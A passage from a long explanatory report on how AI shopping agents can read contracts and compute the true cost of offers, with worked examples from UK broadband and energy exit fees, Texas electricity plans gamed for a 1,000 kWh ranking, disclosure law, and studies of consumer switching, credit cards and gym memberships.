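Two of the sites scored 50 on the tests that could be decided. One had 90% of its tests decided, so its true score was between 45 and 55. The other had blocked most of its pages, so only 15% of its tests could be decided and its true score was between 7.5 and 92.5. A comparison agent could use the same method to report how much of each contract it has read.

### Whether language models read contracts accurately

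Once an agent has the contract, a language model usually has to extract its terms into fields. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) cites earlier work in which models extracted contract terms at least as accurately as people, and more cheaply. But most recent tests use contracts between companies. Broadband, energy and gym contracts have been studied much less, so nobody can give a reliable error rate for the nine fields above.

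The most worrying error is a false report that a clause doesn't exist, because the agent will then confidently record a fee of zero. *ContractEval* (2025), a test of 19 models on commercial contracts, measures this error separately and calls it "laziness". A model can score well on the clauses it finds and still be unsafe for shopping if it often misses others.

Models also have trouble when a contract really is silent. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) gave models ten life insurance contracts and 58 scenarios, and asked whether each contract covered each scenario. The models mostly understood the terms, but their most common mistake was to answer that the insurer would deny a claim when the contract had no clause about the situation. For some claims, the family gets no money either way. The mistake matters more for an agent that fills in fields, because an exclusion is a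 known term, while a gap may mean that the answer is in another document. For most models, the five policies with the most errors included three of the most complicated ones.

A third danger is that the model fills the gap from memory. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) hid one clause in each of 119 recent commercial contracts and tested whether six models could identify it from the rest of the document. They were right 87% of the time, so a model can supply a believable exit-fee clause for a contract it has only partly read. The guess will usually be right for ordinary contracts and wrong for unusual ones, where accuracy matters most when comparing offers. Fifteen contracts produced about three quarters of the errors, and all six models got the same five wrong, so asking a second model to confirm the answer would not have caught those errors.

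Several checks are cheap enough to run on every offer:

- The model must copy out the exact sentence that supports each field, and ordinary software then confirms that the sentence is in the document. This catches most invented terms, though it can't catch a sentence that the model has misunderstood.
- If the model reports that there is no exit fee, the agent searches the full text for words like "terminate", "early" and "remaining months" before accepting it.
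- The agent adds up the extracted charges and compares the result with the checkout. If the fields predict a first payment of £22 and the checkout shows £57, it has missed a £35 fee.
- If two pages disagree, the field stays unknown until the seller clears it up.

The agent should also save a dated copy of each page. When de Valois-Franklin and colleagues repeated most of their checks a day later, about 1.5% had a different result. Nearly all of those changes were between "unknown" and a definite answer, mostly because the program could read a page on one day but not the other. A check just before purchase is still worthwhile, since a price change that day would affect what the buyer pays.

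Much of this work would be unnecessary if sellers published their terms as data, possibly through commerce protocols. Google's Agent Payments Protocol produces a signed record of what the customer authorised and has the merchant sign the checkout it offers. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, and the Universal Commerce Protocol both standardise the checkout itself. These protocols are designed around a purchase, and a renewal price or an exit fee helps the agent only if the seller includes it and states it precisely. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out that "Returns within 30 days, exceptions apply" is easy for a machine to read but doesn't answer the question. Of the 429 sites they could check, only 28 published a profile for the Universal Commerce Protocol, and 21 of those profiles referred to shops on a single hosting platform. For now an agent will usually have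 to read the contract.

### What sellers must disclose

Price-disclosure laws fill some of the fields, but how many depends on the country and the product.

In the United States, a federal rule on unfair or deceptive fees has applied since 12 May 2025, but only to live-event tickets and short-term lodging. Anyone who advertises a price for these, including resale platforms and travel agents, must show the total with all compulsory fees. For example, a resort that charges $199 a night and a $39 resort fee has to advertise $238. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees Frequently Asked Questions*, the total may leave out taxes, shipping and optional extras, but the seller must add these before asking for payment. The total never has to include charges that arise after the purchase, such as a late-payment fee or the cost of damage to a room.

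An agent that takes this "total price" literally will make mistakes. Three nights at the resort come to $714, which fits a budget of $750, but if taxes are 15%, the customer pays $821. For tickets and hotels, the agent should compare the final amounts at checkout, where the rule requires the full figure.

The FTC enforces the rule. In April 2026 the ticket resale company StubHub agreed to pay $10 million to settle allegations that it had broken it (Regulatory Oversight). The FTC has also asked for comments on new fee rules for rented homes (SBA Office of Advocacy, *FTC Seeks Public Input on Unfair or Deceptive Rental Fees*, 2026) and food delivery (FTC, *Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees in Online Food Delivery Services*, 2026), but these early consultations are not binding. By contrast, the Department of Transportation proposed in July 2026 to repeal a 2011 regulation on displaying the full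 airfare (Maharishi, *Trump Administration Moves to Repeal Obama's Airfare Transparency Rule*, 2026). An agent that relies on airlines to advertise the full fare should be ready for that to change.

British rules are much broader. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, almost any advertisement to consumers that includes a price must give the total, including tax and all unavoidable fees. The Competition and Markets Authority's guidance, *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), explains that a seller of monthly contracts with a minimum term can advertise either the total for the whole term or the monthly price with the length of the commitment. If it chooses the monthly price, it must include any joining or set-up fee in the figure for the first month.

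Offer A in the earlier broadband example would break these rules because it adds its £35 set-up fee at the checkout. The company could comply by advertising either £623 for the 18 months or £57 for the first month, followed by the later payments and the length of the contract. Either would give an agent most of what it needs, but neither figure would include the £60 exit fee, because only customers who leave early pay it. The guidance gives a similar example of a 36-month car lease that costs £2,400 at the start and £250 a month after that. The total excludes charges for extra mileage, but the seller must disclose that they exist.

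A total for the minimum term also leaves out what happens afterwards. If the customer can cancel at any time, the total is just the price of one billing period.

Some sellers break the rules anyway. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Another costly penalty as CMA continues its drip pricing crackdown* (2026) reports fines of nearly £900,000 for StubHub's British business and £4.2 million for the AA and BSM driving schools for drip pricing, the practice of adding compulsory charges during the purchase. The electrical retailer Marks Electrical paid £720,000 for signing customers up to extra charges without their express consent. An agent in Britain should therefore check the basket for items it didn't choose. The CMA has also opened an investigation into early termination fees, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, so exit fees may get more attention.

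Standard labels provide some of the fields that a total price leaves out. In Texas, each electricity plan comes with an Electricity Facts Label, which shows the average price per unit at three levels of monthly use, the contract length and any termination fee. A household that uses some other amount has to work out its price from the underlying charges. American credit card offers come with a table of interest rates and fees, including the late-payment fee. The table may give only a range of interest rates, because the lender sets each customer's rate after a credit check. Labels like these are probably the best source for contingent charges.

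### Whether telling the agent counts as telling the customer

Suppose an agent loads a page that states the £60 exit fee, buys offer A, and never tells its customer about the fee. If showing the page to the agent counts as showing it to the customer, the customer will owe £60 for leaving early and can complain only about the agent. Otherwise, the customer may also have a complaint against the broadband company.

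British law hasn't settled whether informing a shopping agent counts as informing the consumer. Regulations from 2013 require an online seller to give the consumer the total price and main characteristics of a product directly before the order. The consumer must also acknowledge that they will have to pay. In *AI shopping agents*, the law firm CMS argues that these requirements make little sense when someone gives an agent broad instructions and never approves the particular product. CMS thinks informing the agent might be enough if it is acting as the consumer's personal agent, much like an assistant or relative you ask to buy something with your card, but it describes the law here as untested.

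Comparing an AI agent to a human assistant favours sellers. A shop cannot know whether a customer's assistant passed on the return policy, and it would be odd to cancel the sale because the assistant forgot. But an employer can ask an assistant what they read and choose a better one next time, while a customer may never learn what an AI agent saw. Also, if disclosing terms to the agent always counts as disclosing them to the customer, a seller could put its worst terms on pages that agents load and people never open.

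Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) explains that, under guidance the CMA published in March 2026, a business is responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. This could help a customer whose shopping service failed to mention the exit fee, but it doesn't decide whether the broadband company had met its own duty by showing the fee to that service. CMS adds that a shopping agent which offers to buy a product at a stated price may itself have to give the total price, the seller's identity and any cancellation right. An agent that quotes only a headline price could therefore be breaking the law even if the seller's page was complete.

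Any dispute would also depend on proof. At the four companies that de Valois-Franklin and colleagues studied in detail, the only evidence of the terms before purchase was the agent's own record. That record shows what the agent reports having seen, and the seller can dispute it. An offer signed by the seller would prove that the seller had committed to the terms, and a copy made by an independent witness would prove that the page had displayed them. Until the law is clearer, an agent can avoid most of the problem by showing the customer the completed list of fields and getting approval before buying.

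### Which sellers the agent can see

Some sellers keep agents out, so an agent can obtain the full terms of every offer it finds and still miss the best one. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues sent two kinds of automated visitor, which openly identified themselves, to the home pages of 555 merchants. Neither kind could read the page at 105 of the sites (19%). The figure was 8% for lodging, 29% for retail and 43% for travel, though the travel group had only 35 sites. The researchers can't say how many of these sites were deliberately refusing agents, since some may have been faulty or closed to visitors from the test location.

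An agent that works in the customer's own browser may see more. In the detailed study, three of the four companies blocked automated visitors that identified themselves, but an AI assistant in an ordinary browser, with a person approving each step, could read all three companies' sites. Whether a shop may forbid such agents is still in dispute. In August 2026 a US appeals court threw out a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity, whose shopping agent worked inside customers' Amazon accounts without identifying itself.

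Commissions can narrow the search in a less visible way. If sellers pay the agent's operator for each sale, the operator has a reason to search only the sellers that pay. The agent may still rank those sellers' offers accurately. In the earlier example, choosing the best of ten offers by total cost saved the customer about £11.10. Choosing from a random five of the ten would save about £8.40. The loss would be larger if the missing sellers tended to be cheaper, which is plausible because they have no commission to cover.

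The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) lists limited searches and hidden incentives among the risks of shopping agents, but gives no figures on how common they are. CMS says that an agent could be misleading consumers if it doesn't disclose that a seller has paid for promotion. Such disclosure covers sellers that appear in the results, but it is less clear whether it would help with sellers left out for not paying, since customers can't tell that they are missing. An agent can reveal these omissions by listing the sellers it searched, the ones it couldn't read and the ones that pay its operator.

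## Computing the cost from usage, fees and exit charges

Once an agent has an offer's terms, it can add them up over whatever period matters to the customer:

total cost = fixed charges + usage charges + expected contingent charges + expected exit cost.

Fixed charges are amounts the customer always pays, such as a set-up fee or a monthly subscription. To calculate usage charges, the agent multiplies price by usage for each billing period and adds the results. Credits count as negative charges. The agent multiplies each contingent charge by its probability, or by the number of times the customer is likely to incur it. The expected exit cost includes the exit fee and any savings the customer misses because the fee keeps them in the contract.

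Offer A, the broadband deal advertised at £22 a month, has fixed charges of £395 over a year and no usage charge. If the company charges £12 for each late payment and the customer tends to pay late twice a year, that adds £24. The customer thinks there is a one-in-four chance of moving house at the end of the year and owing the £60 exit fee, which adds £15. The expected total is £434. Offer B, with the same late-payment fee and no exit fee, comes to £372.

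This customer will pay £419 if they stay and £479 if they move, so £434 is an average they will never pay. Averages are a fair way to compare offers when the amounts are this small, but they work less well for rare and very large losses.

The agent should use the same period for every offer. Offer A's £35 set-up fee adds nearly £6 a month over six months, but only about £2 a month over 18. The best period to use is how long the customer expects to need the service. If the contract lasts longer than that, the total should include the cost of leaving early. If it ends sooner, the agent has to predict the price that follows.

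### Why average usage isn't enough

Home broadband usually costs the same however much the customer uses it, but the cost of electricity depends on usage. Multiplying the household's average monthly usage by the price per kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit in which suppliers sell electricity, works on a flat tariff because twelve months of average usage add up to the real year's total. It fails when the tariff has a threshold, a level of usage at which the price changes or a fee or credit applies.

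Suppose a plan charges 10.8¢ per kWh but takes $65 off the bill in any month when usage is between 999 and 1,200 kWh. A household that alternates between 700 and 1,500 kWh averages 1,100. An agent that uses the average will apply the credit every month and estimate a monthly bill of $53.80. But the household never gets the credit, and its bills average $118.80.

The agent can also overestimate the cost. A household that alternates between 800 and 1,100 kWh a month averages 950, which is too low for the credit, so the agent will estimate $102.60 a month. But the household gets the credit every second month and pays an average of $70.10.

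Even monthly figures can be misleading if they cover calendar months and the billing periods are different. A household that uses a steady 34 kWh a day will use 952 kWh in a 28-day billing period and 1,054 kWh in a 31-day one. On this plan, the three extra days would reduce the bill by about $54.

### Texas plans designed for 1,000 kWh

Those terms come from a real plan in Texas, where most households choose their electricity company. The state's Public Utility Commission runs a comparison site, Power to Choose, which by default ranks plans from cheapest to most expensive by their average price at exactly 1,000 kWh a month.

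Knowledge Problem's *Gaming the Rankings on the Texas Power to Choose Website*, an undated post by the economist Michael Giberson, describes a search that found 290 plans in downtown Houston. The top result was a 12-month plan from Texans Energy at 4.3¢ per kWh, when the national average was about 11¢ or 12¢. That price came from a 10.8¢ rate and a $65 credit, which reduced the cost of 1,000 kWh from $108 to $43. The other nine plans on the first page used similar designs. A flat-rate plan from Discount Power, which averaged about 8¢, appeared further down.

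The plan at the top of the list costs more than the other plan for a household that uses 800 kWh a month for four months of the year, 1,100 a month for another four and 1,500 a month for the rest.

| Usage in the month | Texans Energy, advertised at 4.3¢ | Flat 8¢ plan |
|---|---|---|
| 800 kWh | $86.40 | $64.00 |
| 1,100 kWh | $53.80 | $88.00 |
| 1,500 kWh | $162.00 | $120.00 |
| Whole year, four months of each | $1,208.80 | $1,088.00 |

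The household averages 1,133 kWh a month, which falls within the range for the credit. An agent that used this average would predict a yearly cost of $688.80 and recommend the Texans Energy plan as a saving of almost $400. The household would instead lose $120.80. The agent's $520 error comes entirely from the eight months in which it wrongly predicted a credit.

A plan's Electricity Facts Label gives average prices at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 kWh, but an agent can't estimate bills at other usage levels just by drawing a straight line between them. In October 2025, Power Choice Texas' *Choose Electricity*, a private comparison page, showed a plan called Maxx Saver Value 24 with estimated bills of $115 at 500 kWh, $99 at 1,000 and $318 at 2,000. The bill rises by $219 between 1,000 and 2,000 kWh, or about 22¢ per kWh. The plan therefore seems to charge about $5 a month plus 22¢ per kWh, with a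 credit of roughly $125 once usage reaches 1,000 kWh. A household using 800 kWh would then pay about $181, whereas a straight line between the bills at 500 and 1,000 kWh gives about $105.

The reconstruction relies on a guess that the credit starts at 1,000 kWh, so an agent that can open the label should use the underlying charges instead. The agent can still check its formula against the three average prices. If the formula doesn't reproduce all three, it probably omits a charge.

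### Whether careful buyers have anything to fear

Giberson doesn't think this gaming of the rankings is a serious problem. He acknowledges that the plans can trap the unwary, but considers the traps "easy to avoid" because customers can re-sort the list for a different level of usage, read the label or pick a plan without gimmicks. He also argues that competition among more than 50 suppliers is good for customers overall. Texans in areas with a monopoly supplier may have only two or three options.

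His own examples give this some support. Discount Power had another plan on the first page, Prime 24, at 11.04¢ per kWh with a $65 credit for any month above 999 kWh. Unlike the Texans Energy credit, this one has no upper limit. The table shows a year's cost on each plan for three households.

| Usage profile | Texans Energy (4.3¢) | Prime 24 (4.5¢) | Flat plan (8¢) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 kWh every month | $645.60 | $677.28 | $1,056.00 |
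| Four months each at 800, 1,100 and 1,500 kWh | $1,208.80 | $981.44 | $1,088.00 |
| 900 kWh every month | $1,166.40 | $1,192.32 | $864.00 |

Each plan is the cheapest for one of the households. Prime 24, a plan designed for the rankings, is cheapest for the household with varied usage, which pays about $107 less than on the flat plan. That household would have lost this saving under a rule that rejected every plan with a credit.

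But finding Prime 24 takes more than "a little care", because the household needs twelve monthly usage figures and a separate calculation for each plan. Re-sorting the list doesn't help much, since the household's average usage is closest to the 1,000 kWh setting that produced the misleading order. Few people will do these calculations for 290 plans, though a program can do them in seconds.

Careful buyers also have to predict their usage. If the same household uses 10% less every month, perhaps because of a mild summer, its 1,100 kWh months fall to 990 and lose the credit. Prime 24 then costs $1,091.30, compared with $979.20 on the flat plan. If usage is 10% higher than expected, Prime 24 is cheaper by about $65. Averaged over the three cases, it is cheaper by only about $20. An agent should run this test before recommending a plan, and tell the customer when a small change in usage would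 make a different plan cheaper.

Giberson's argument therefore holds fairly well for a buyer who does the full calculation and has predictable usage, but it has little bearing on other buyers. If sellers recover the cost of the credits from customers who miss them, as in Gabaix and Laibson's model of hidden add-ons, the careful buyer's savings depend on those customers' mistakes.

According to Zhulati's *Power to Choose*, a guide published by the private marketplace Compare Power, the state site still works in much the same way. It shows prices at the same three usage levels and by default sorts them at 1,000 kWh. Compare Power earns commissions from electricity companies when customers enrol through it, so it has an interest in pointing out the state site's limits. But Zhulati concedes that the default ranking is fair to homes that use about 1,000 kWh a month.

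Zhulati quotes the Electricity Facts Label of a current plan, 4Change Energy's Maxx Saver Select 24, which advertises a price of 10.5¢ per kWh at 1,000 kWh. The plan charges 14.8827¢ per kWh for energy, plus the cost of delivery over the local network. It gives a $100 credit to customers who use at least 1,000 kWh. A customer who uses 1,000 kWh pays $105.00, but one who uses 999 kWh misses the credit and pays $204.80.

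Zhulati's figures imply a bill of about $5 plus 20¢ per kWh, including delivery, before the credit. After the credit, the household with varied usage would pay about $1,980 a year, or 14.6¢ per kWh. This is much more than the advertised price, but the plan may still be a good choice. In early December 2026, Compare Power listed another 24-month plan from 4Change, called One Rate, at 16.7¢. If that rate stays about the same at other levels of usage, One Rate would cost the household $2,271 a year. With 10% less usage, One Rate would be cheaper by about $64.

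Much of the data for these calculations already exists. Texas smart meters record usage every 15 minutes, and customers can look up their history on the Smart Meter Texas website. An agent with permission to read that history could calculate what each plan would have cost over the past year, although someone who has just moved in will have no history at that address. The agent could also monitor usage during the contract. On the Maxx Saver Select plan, a household about to finish its billing period at 950 kWh would save about $90 by using another 50 kWh of electricity it doesn't need.

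### How well people choose for themselves

Evidence from Britain suggests that many people would get this calculation wrong even with much simpler tariffs. In *Do consumers switch to the best supplier?*, Wilson and Waddams Price (2010) studied electricity customers who said they had switched only because of price. As a group, they saved less than half of what they could have, and at least 17% ended up worse off.

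The economists had set out their method in a 2007 working paper, which the University of East Anglia later reprinted in its evidence to Parliament. They used two surveys, from 2000 and 2005, with 318 and 154 customers who had switched purely on price. For each customer they calculated the cost of the old supplier, the new one and every available alternative. Conditions for shoppers were close to ideal, because electricity is the same whoever sells it, each supplier offered a single tariff for each payment method, and customers could leave without a fee on 28 days' notice.

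The working paper's figures differ a little from those in the published article. Depending on the survey and the assumptions, customers gained between 28% and 51% of the savings available, and only 8% to 19% chose the cheapest supplier. Choosing at random would have found the cheapest supplier 7% to 14% of the time. Between 20% and 32% moved to a more expensive supplier and paid an average of £14 to £35 a year more than before. Some of these customers picked a tariff that would have cost more than their old one at any level of usage.

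Wilson and Waddams Price tested other causes because the effort of searching can explain why someone misses the best deal, but not why they would switch to a worse one.

The one explanation the 2010 article definitely rules out is that customers misjudged how much electricity they would use. The researchers worked from each customer's own estimate of their spending, so a choice counted as a mistake only if it was wrong by that estimate. Raising or lowering usage by 10% made little difference to the results.

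Some people might also have preferred a certain kind of tariff, such as one without a fixed fee, but the gains were mostly unrelated to the type of tariff people chose. The clearest exception was 18 customers in the 2000 survey who moved from a tariff with no fixed fee to one with a fee. Under one set of assumptions, 78% of them lost money, but the group is too small to explain the overall pattern.

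Discounts for buying gas and electricity together did not seem to be the problem either, since customers who bought both from one company did at least as well as the others.

Customers who said that a sales agent had influenced them did no worse than the rest, and neither did those who said they had been signed up without their consent. This is some evidence against misleading sales tactics as the cause. Such tactics were a plausible explanation, because the industry had a bad reputation for doorstep selling and the regulator had fined one supplier £2 million. The evidence is weaker than the test of usage, because only about 35 people in the sample mentioned a sales agent, only about ten said they had been "conned", and customers who were misled may not know it. The working paper nevertheless concludes that "pure decision error" fits the results best.

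Having too many options may cause some of these errors. *Irrationality in Consumers' Switching Decisions* (Wilson and Waddams Price, 2005), an earlier analysis of the 2000 survey, found that customers chose less well in regions with more suppliers. By 2007 the same researchers were less sure, because the pattern appeared under only some of their assumptions and much of the variation came from two Scottish regions that may have been unusual in other ways. The British results make it hard to believe that most people can easily avoid the traps, but they do not establish that a list of 290 plans makes Texans choose worse.

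The surveys are more than 20 years old, and the 2000 survey deliberately oversampled low-income households. Still, even a basic program can prevent the errors they found. Given the same spending estimates and a complete list of tariffs, it would have found the cheapest supplier for everyone. By the researchers' measure, the average saving would have been £44 to £49 a year instead of £18 to £19.

### The exit fee as the price of a lost option

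An exit fee can cost a customer money even if they never pay it. A customer who can leave for free has an option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to switch if a better deal appears. An exit fee makes this option less valuable or removes it.

Maxx Saver Value 24, the Texas plan with a bill of $99 at 1,000 kWh, charges customers $20 for each month left in its 24-month term if they leave early. The savings from a cheaper plan also add up month by month, so switching saves money over the rest of the term only if the new plan is more than $20 a month cheaper. That is about a fifth of the $99 bill, and few new offers are likely to be that much cheaper.

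Suppose there is a 40% chance that a plan costing $15 a month less will appear after six months. A customer who is free to leave would then save $15 a month for the remaining 18 months, or $270. The expected saving is 0.4 × $270 = $108, or $4.50 a month over the 24 months. On Maxx Saver Value 24, the exit fee at that point would be $360, which is more than the $270 saved by switching, so the customer would stay and the expected saving would be zero. A similar plan with no exit fee would be the better choice if it cost less than $4.50 a month extra.

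Many other Texas plans charge a fixed exit fee instead, often $150. If a cheaper plan saves $15 a month, switching is worthwhile when more than ten months remain on the contract. A customer who switches six months into a 24-month contract would pay the $150 and still save $120 overall. The fee costs them $150 if the cheaper plan appears and nothing if it doesn't, an average of $60, or $2.50 a month over the contract.

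Customers may also have to leave for reasons that have nothing to do with price. If the two kinds of exit can't both happen, the last part of the total-cost formula is

expected exit cost = (chance of having to leave × fee) + (chance of a better offer × the smaller of the fee and the saving).

The chance of having to leave matters less for electricity than for offer A's broadband because, according to Power Choice Texas, the plans it lists waive the exit fee for customers who are moving out.

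The chance of a better offer is hard to estimate. In the example, the freedom to switch is worth $4.50 a month if that chance is 40%, but only $2.25 if it is 20%. At 40%, the value falls to $3 if the cheaper plan appears after twelve months instead of six. An agent could use past price movements as a rough guide, then check whether its recommendation holds across a range of guesses. It should also consider who will be watching the market, because a customer who never looks for a better deal gains nothing from being free to take one, while an agent that checks every month can use that freedom fully.

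### Exit fees on British energy tariffs

In Britain, exit fees mostly apply to fixed tariffs, which hold the price of each unit for an agreed term. Uswitch's *Exit fees* lists what 16 suppliers were charging in July 2026. 100Green and Utilita charged nothing. The others charged £25 to £100 per fuel, most commonly around £50 to £75, so a household with both gas and electricity would usually have paid £100 to £150 to leave. Several suppliers' fees varied by tariff. E.ON Next's ranged from £25 to £100 per fuel, so an agent needs the fee for the particular tariff.

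The rules limit when a supplier can charge the fee:

- A customer can cancel without a fee in the first 14 days.
- No fee applies in the last 49 days of the fixed term. The customer can apply to switch earlier, as long as the switch itself takes place within those 49 days, as MoneySavingExpert (2017) explains.
- Customers who move house don't usually pay the fee.
- Changing to another tariff from the same supplier may or may not trigger it. Uswitch advises customers to check, while ScottishPower's *When do you pay an exit fee?* promises no fee for moving to another of its tariffs.

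The 49-day rule affects when leaving is worthwhile. Say a household has eight months left on its contract, a £100 exit fee and an offer that would save it £14 a month. It can leave without a fee in about six and a half months, when the last 49 days begin. If the same offer is still available then, leaving now would save only about £90 more than waiting, which is less than the fee, so waiting is better. If the offer seems likely to disappear, leaving now is better, because eight months of savings come to £112, which is £12 more than the fee.

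Savings also vary with the season. A household with gas heating uses far more energy in January than in July, so a lower unit price saves it most in winter. Eight months starting in October would therefore save more than eight months starting in March, which miss much of the heating season. The agent should apply the new price to the expected usage in each remaining month, as it did for the Texas plans.

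Exit fees protect suppliers from losses as well as discouraging customers from leaving. Octopus Energy's *Why do some fixed tariffs have exit fees?* explains that the company buys a customer's energy for the whole term at the start. If market prices fall and the customer leaves, it has to sell the unused energy at a loss. Octopus usually went without exit fees but introduced them when prices became volatile, in 2022 and again in March 2026. It argues that the fees allow it to offer lower fixed rates. Octopus has an interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound, and a customer who is unlikely to leave may do well to accept a fee in return for a lower rate. According to Switchcraft's *exit fees*, licence conditions require the fee to be proportionate and no higher than the supplier's direct economic loss.

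Exit fees can change a great deal within a year. MoneySavingExpert (2022) compared exit fees on dual-fuel deals in June 2021 and June 2022, after energy prices had soared. EDF's fee on two-year deals rose from £70 to £300, and Outfox the Market's fee on one-year deals rose from either nothing or £67 to £600. An agent that relied on the 2021 fees in June 2022 would have underestimated the cost of leaving these deals by at least £230.

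The chance of finding a better offer depends on whether prices are rising or falling. The price cap, which limits what suppliers can charge on their default tariffs, will rise by 26% in January 2027, according to Ofgem's *Energy price cap to rise by 26% from January 2027*. A household that fixed its price before the rise probably won't find anything cheaper this winter, so its exit fee matters little for now. The fee would matter more if prices then fell sharply while the household still had most of a year left on its contract.

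An agent also needs to know the rules, because a contract can contradict them. Ofgem's *British Gas pays out £2.65 million over invalid exit fees and overcharging* describes a 2018 case in which British Gas gave 2.5 million customers terms that wrongly said exit fees applied during the last 49 days of a contract. The company charged 1,698 people a total of £64,968, or about £38 each. An agent that accurately copied the fee from one of those contracts would have advised customers to stay up to seven weeks longer than necessary.

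## Predicting what happens when an introductory price ends

Many customers stay on an expensive contract even when they could leave for free. An agent considering an offer with an introductory rate therefore has to predict how long its customer will keep paying after the price rises, and it can't learn this from the contract.

Suppose one offer costs £20 a month for 12 months and £45 a month after that, and another costs £28 a month throughout. The customer needs the service for 36 months, neither offer has an exit fee, and anyone who leaves the first offer can still get the £28 price.

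The introductory offer saves £8 a month for a year, or £96. After the rise it costs £17 a month more than the alternative, which cancels the saving in 96 / 17 = 5.6 months. A customer who leaves after five payments of £45 is £11 better off than with the alternative, and one who leaves after six is £6 worse off. A customer who never leaves pays £1,320 over the three years, compared with £1,008 for the alternative.

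### The break-even chance of leaving

Let q be the chance that the customer leaves after each payment at the higher price, and n the number of months still to go when the price rises. The average number of payments at the higher price is then

(1 − (1 − q)^n) / q.

With q at 5% and n at 24, this comes to about 14.2 months. At £17 a month, the customer overpays by £241. They saved £96 in the first year, so the introductory offer costs £145 more overall than the constant one.

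| Chance of leaving each month | Average months at £45 | Introductory offer compared with £28 throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | £62 cheaper |
| 17.5% | 5.7 | about the same |
| 10% | 9.2 | £60 dearer |
| 5% | 14.2 | £145 dearer |
| 2% | 19.2 | £231 dearer |
| 0% | 24.0 | £312 dearer |

The break-even chance of leaving, about 17.5% each month, is high. A customer with that chance is 90% likely to have left within a year of the price rise, but still gains nothing on average from the low introductory price.

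The averages also combine very different outcomes. At 5% a month, about 23% of customers leave early enough to gain, while 31% stay to the end and lose the full £312. For the same reason, an agent that uses the average chance of leaving for the whole market can badly misjudge an offer. If half of all customers have a 35% chance of leaving each month and the other half never leave, the average chance is 17.5%, but the offer costs the group £132 more per person.

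The calculation also assumes that £28 will still be available a year from now. If the second offer guarantees £28 for three years and the best replacement after a year costs £32, a customer who leaves the introductory offer the day its price rises pays an extra £4 a month for 24 months. The total of £96 equals what they saved in the first year.

### Credit cards with a low first rate

In 1995 a large American bank ran an experiment that tested how well people predict what they will do when an introductory price ends. It mailed credit card offers to 600,000 people, divided at random into six equal groups. Each group was offered a different combination of introductory interest rate and period, after which every card charged 16%. Shui and Ausubel (2004), in *Consumer Time Inconsistency*, analysed who accepted and how much they borrowed over the next two years.

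A credit card with an introductory rate of 4.9% for six months can cost more over a year than one with an introductory rate of 7.9% for twelve. The first card's rate is three percentage points lower for six months, then 8.1 points higher for the next six. If the debt stays steady until it is repaid or moved elsewhere, the first card is cheaper only if that happens within about 2.2 months after its rate rises.

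The 4.9% card was accepted by 1.07% of people and the 7.9% card by 0.94%, a small difference but unlikely to be due to chance. Yet the effective interest rate customers ended up paying was 10.23% on the 4.9% card and 8.32% on the 7.9% card, a difference of about $50 on the average debt of $2,500. In *Time Inconsistency in the Credit Card Market*, Shui (2004) calculated what each holder of the 4.9% card would have paid for the same borrowing on the terms of the 7.9% card. The results showed that 42% would have saved more than $10, while only 21% would have paid more.

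People had no trouble comparing offers that differed only in their rate. Among four six-month offers, take-up fell steadily from 1.07% at a rate of 4.9% to 0.65% at 7.9%. But they seem to have misjudged the value of a longer introductory period. An agent that sorts cards by introductory rate will make the same mistake, even though it could quickly calculate the interest for several repayment dates.

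Over 35% of the customers who had accepted a card were still borrowing on it after two years, although qualified households were receiving an average of at least three new card offers a month. A typical offer charged 5.9% interest for six months, and 96% of the cardholders were still creditworthy enough to get it. These customers had also switched at least once before, when they took the card.

Shui's explanation is that the trouble of switching varies from month to month, and that people accept an offer when it reaches them at a convenient time. Shui values the average effort and annoyance of switching at $150. Moving a $2,500 debt from 16% to 5.9% for six months saves only about $126, so staying makes some sense. Software that fills in the forms itself avoids nearly all of that trouble.

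The experiment is limited because only about 1% of people accepted any of the cards, and those who did had somewhat weaker credit records than the whole group. Also, nobody saw two offers side by side, so the preference for the shorter one is inferred from comparing groups.

It is also unclear whether the choice was a mistake. People may have underestimated how long they would borrow, or they may have known that a long period of cheap credit would tempt them to spend, and picked the shorter one to restrain themselves. Shui's estimates fit both explanations about equally well. An agent that finds the longer card for a customer who wanted that restraint saves them interest but removes the restraint, so it is worth asking how they plan to repay.

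### Gym memberships and forgotten subscriptions

People predict their own behaviour poorly. DellaVigna and Malmendier's *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* compared the contracts of 7,752 members at three New England health clubs with the clubs' electronic record of every visit over about three years. Members on monthly contracts of more than $70 came 4.3 times a month on average, and so paid over $17 a visit. A ten-visit pass cost $10 a visit, and 80% of these members would have paid less using passes.

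Members expected to come 9.5 times a month but came about 4.2 times. At 9.5 visits, a $70 membership costs $7.40 a visit, well below the price per visit with the pass, so the choice was reasonable given their forecast. An agent that asked these members how often they would exercise and calculated correctly from their answers would have recommended the same bad contract.

Members were too optimistic about cancelling as well. The monthly contract renewed automatically until the member cancelled, while the annual one, priced at ten monthly fees, expired. Monthly members were paying extra for the freedom to leave, yet they were 17% more likely than annual members to stay beyond a year. On average, members cancelled 2.3 full months after their last visit, a delay that cost almost $200 at the standard fee of $85 a month.

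DellaVigna and Malmendier think overconfidence explains these results best, though they accept that pressure from the clubs' sales staff could explain most of them. Forgetting to cancel would explain the delay but not why members overestimated how often they would visit. Whatever the cause, an agent can respond by giving more weight to a customer's records than to their promises. If bank statements show that a customer paid for their last streaming service for eight months after they stopped watching it, the agent can estimate q better from those statements than from the customer's promise that "I'll definitely cancel."

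Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, measured such delays across much larger businesses by looking at what happens when a bank replaces a payment card. Subscribers usually have to give each service the new details, so doing nothing ends a subscription instead of renewing it. The economists followed 635,021 subscriptions to ten popular American services, all held by people who got a new card 6, 12 or 18 months after signing up. The share of customers still subscribed fell by about 8 percentage points a month around the replacement, compared with 2 points in other months.

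Some of those customers might have moved the subscription to another card, which would look like a cancellation in the data. The economists checked this by looking at what else people bought. Average spending on the card fell from $2,202 to $1,928 in the month of replacement but had risen to $2,114 two months later, and grocery spending recovered completely, so few people seem to have stopped using the card. But about 20% of accounts that dropped a service for two months or more later came back to it, so some of the lapses were probably accidents.

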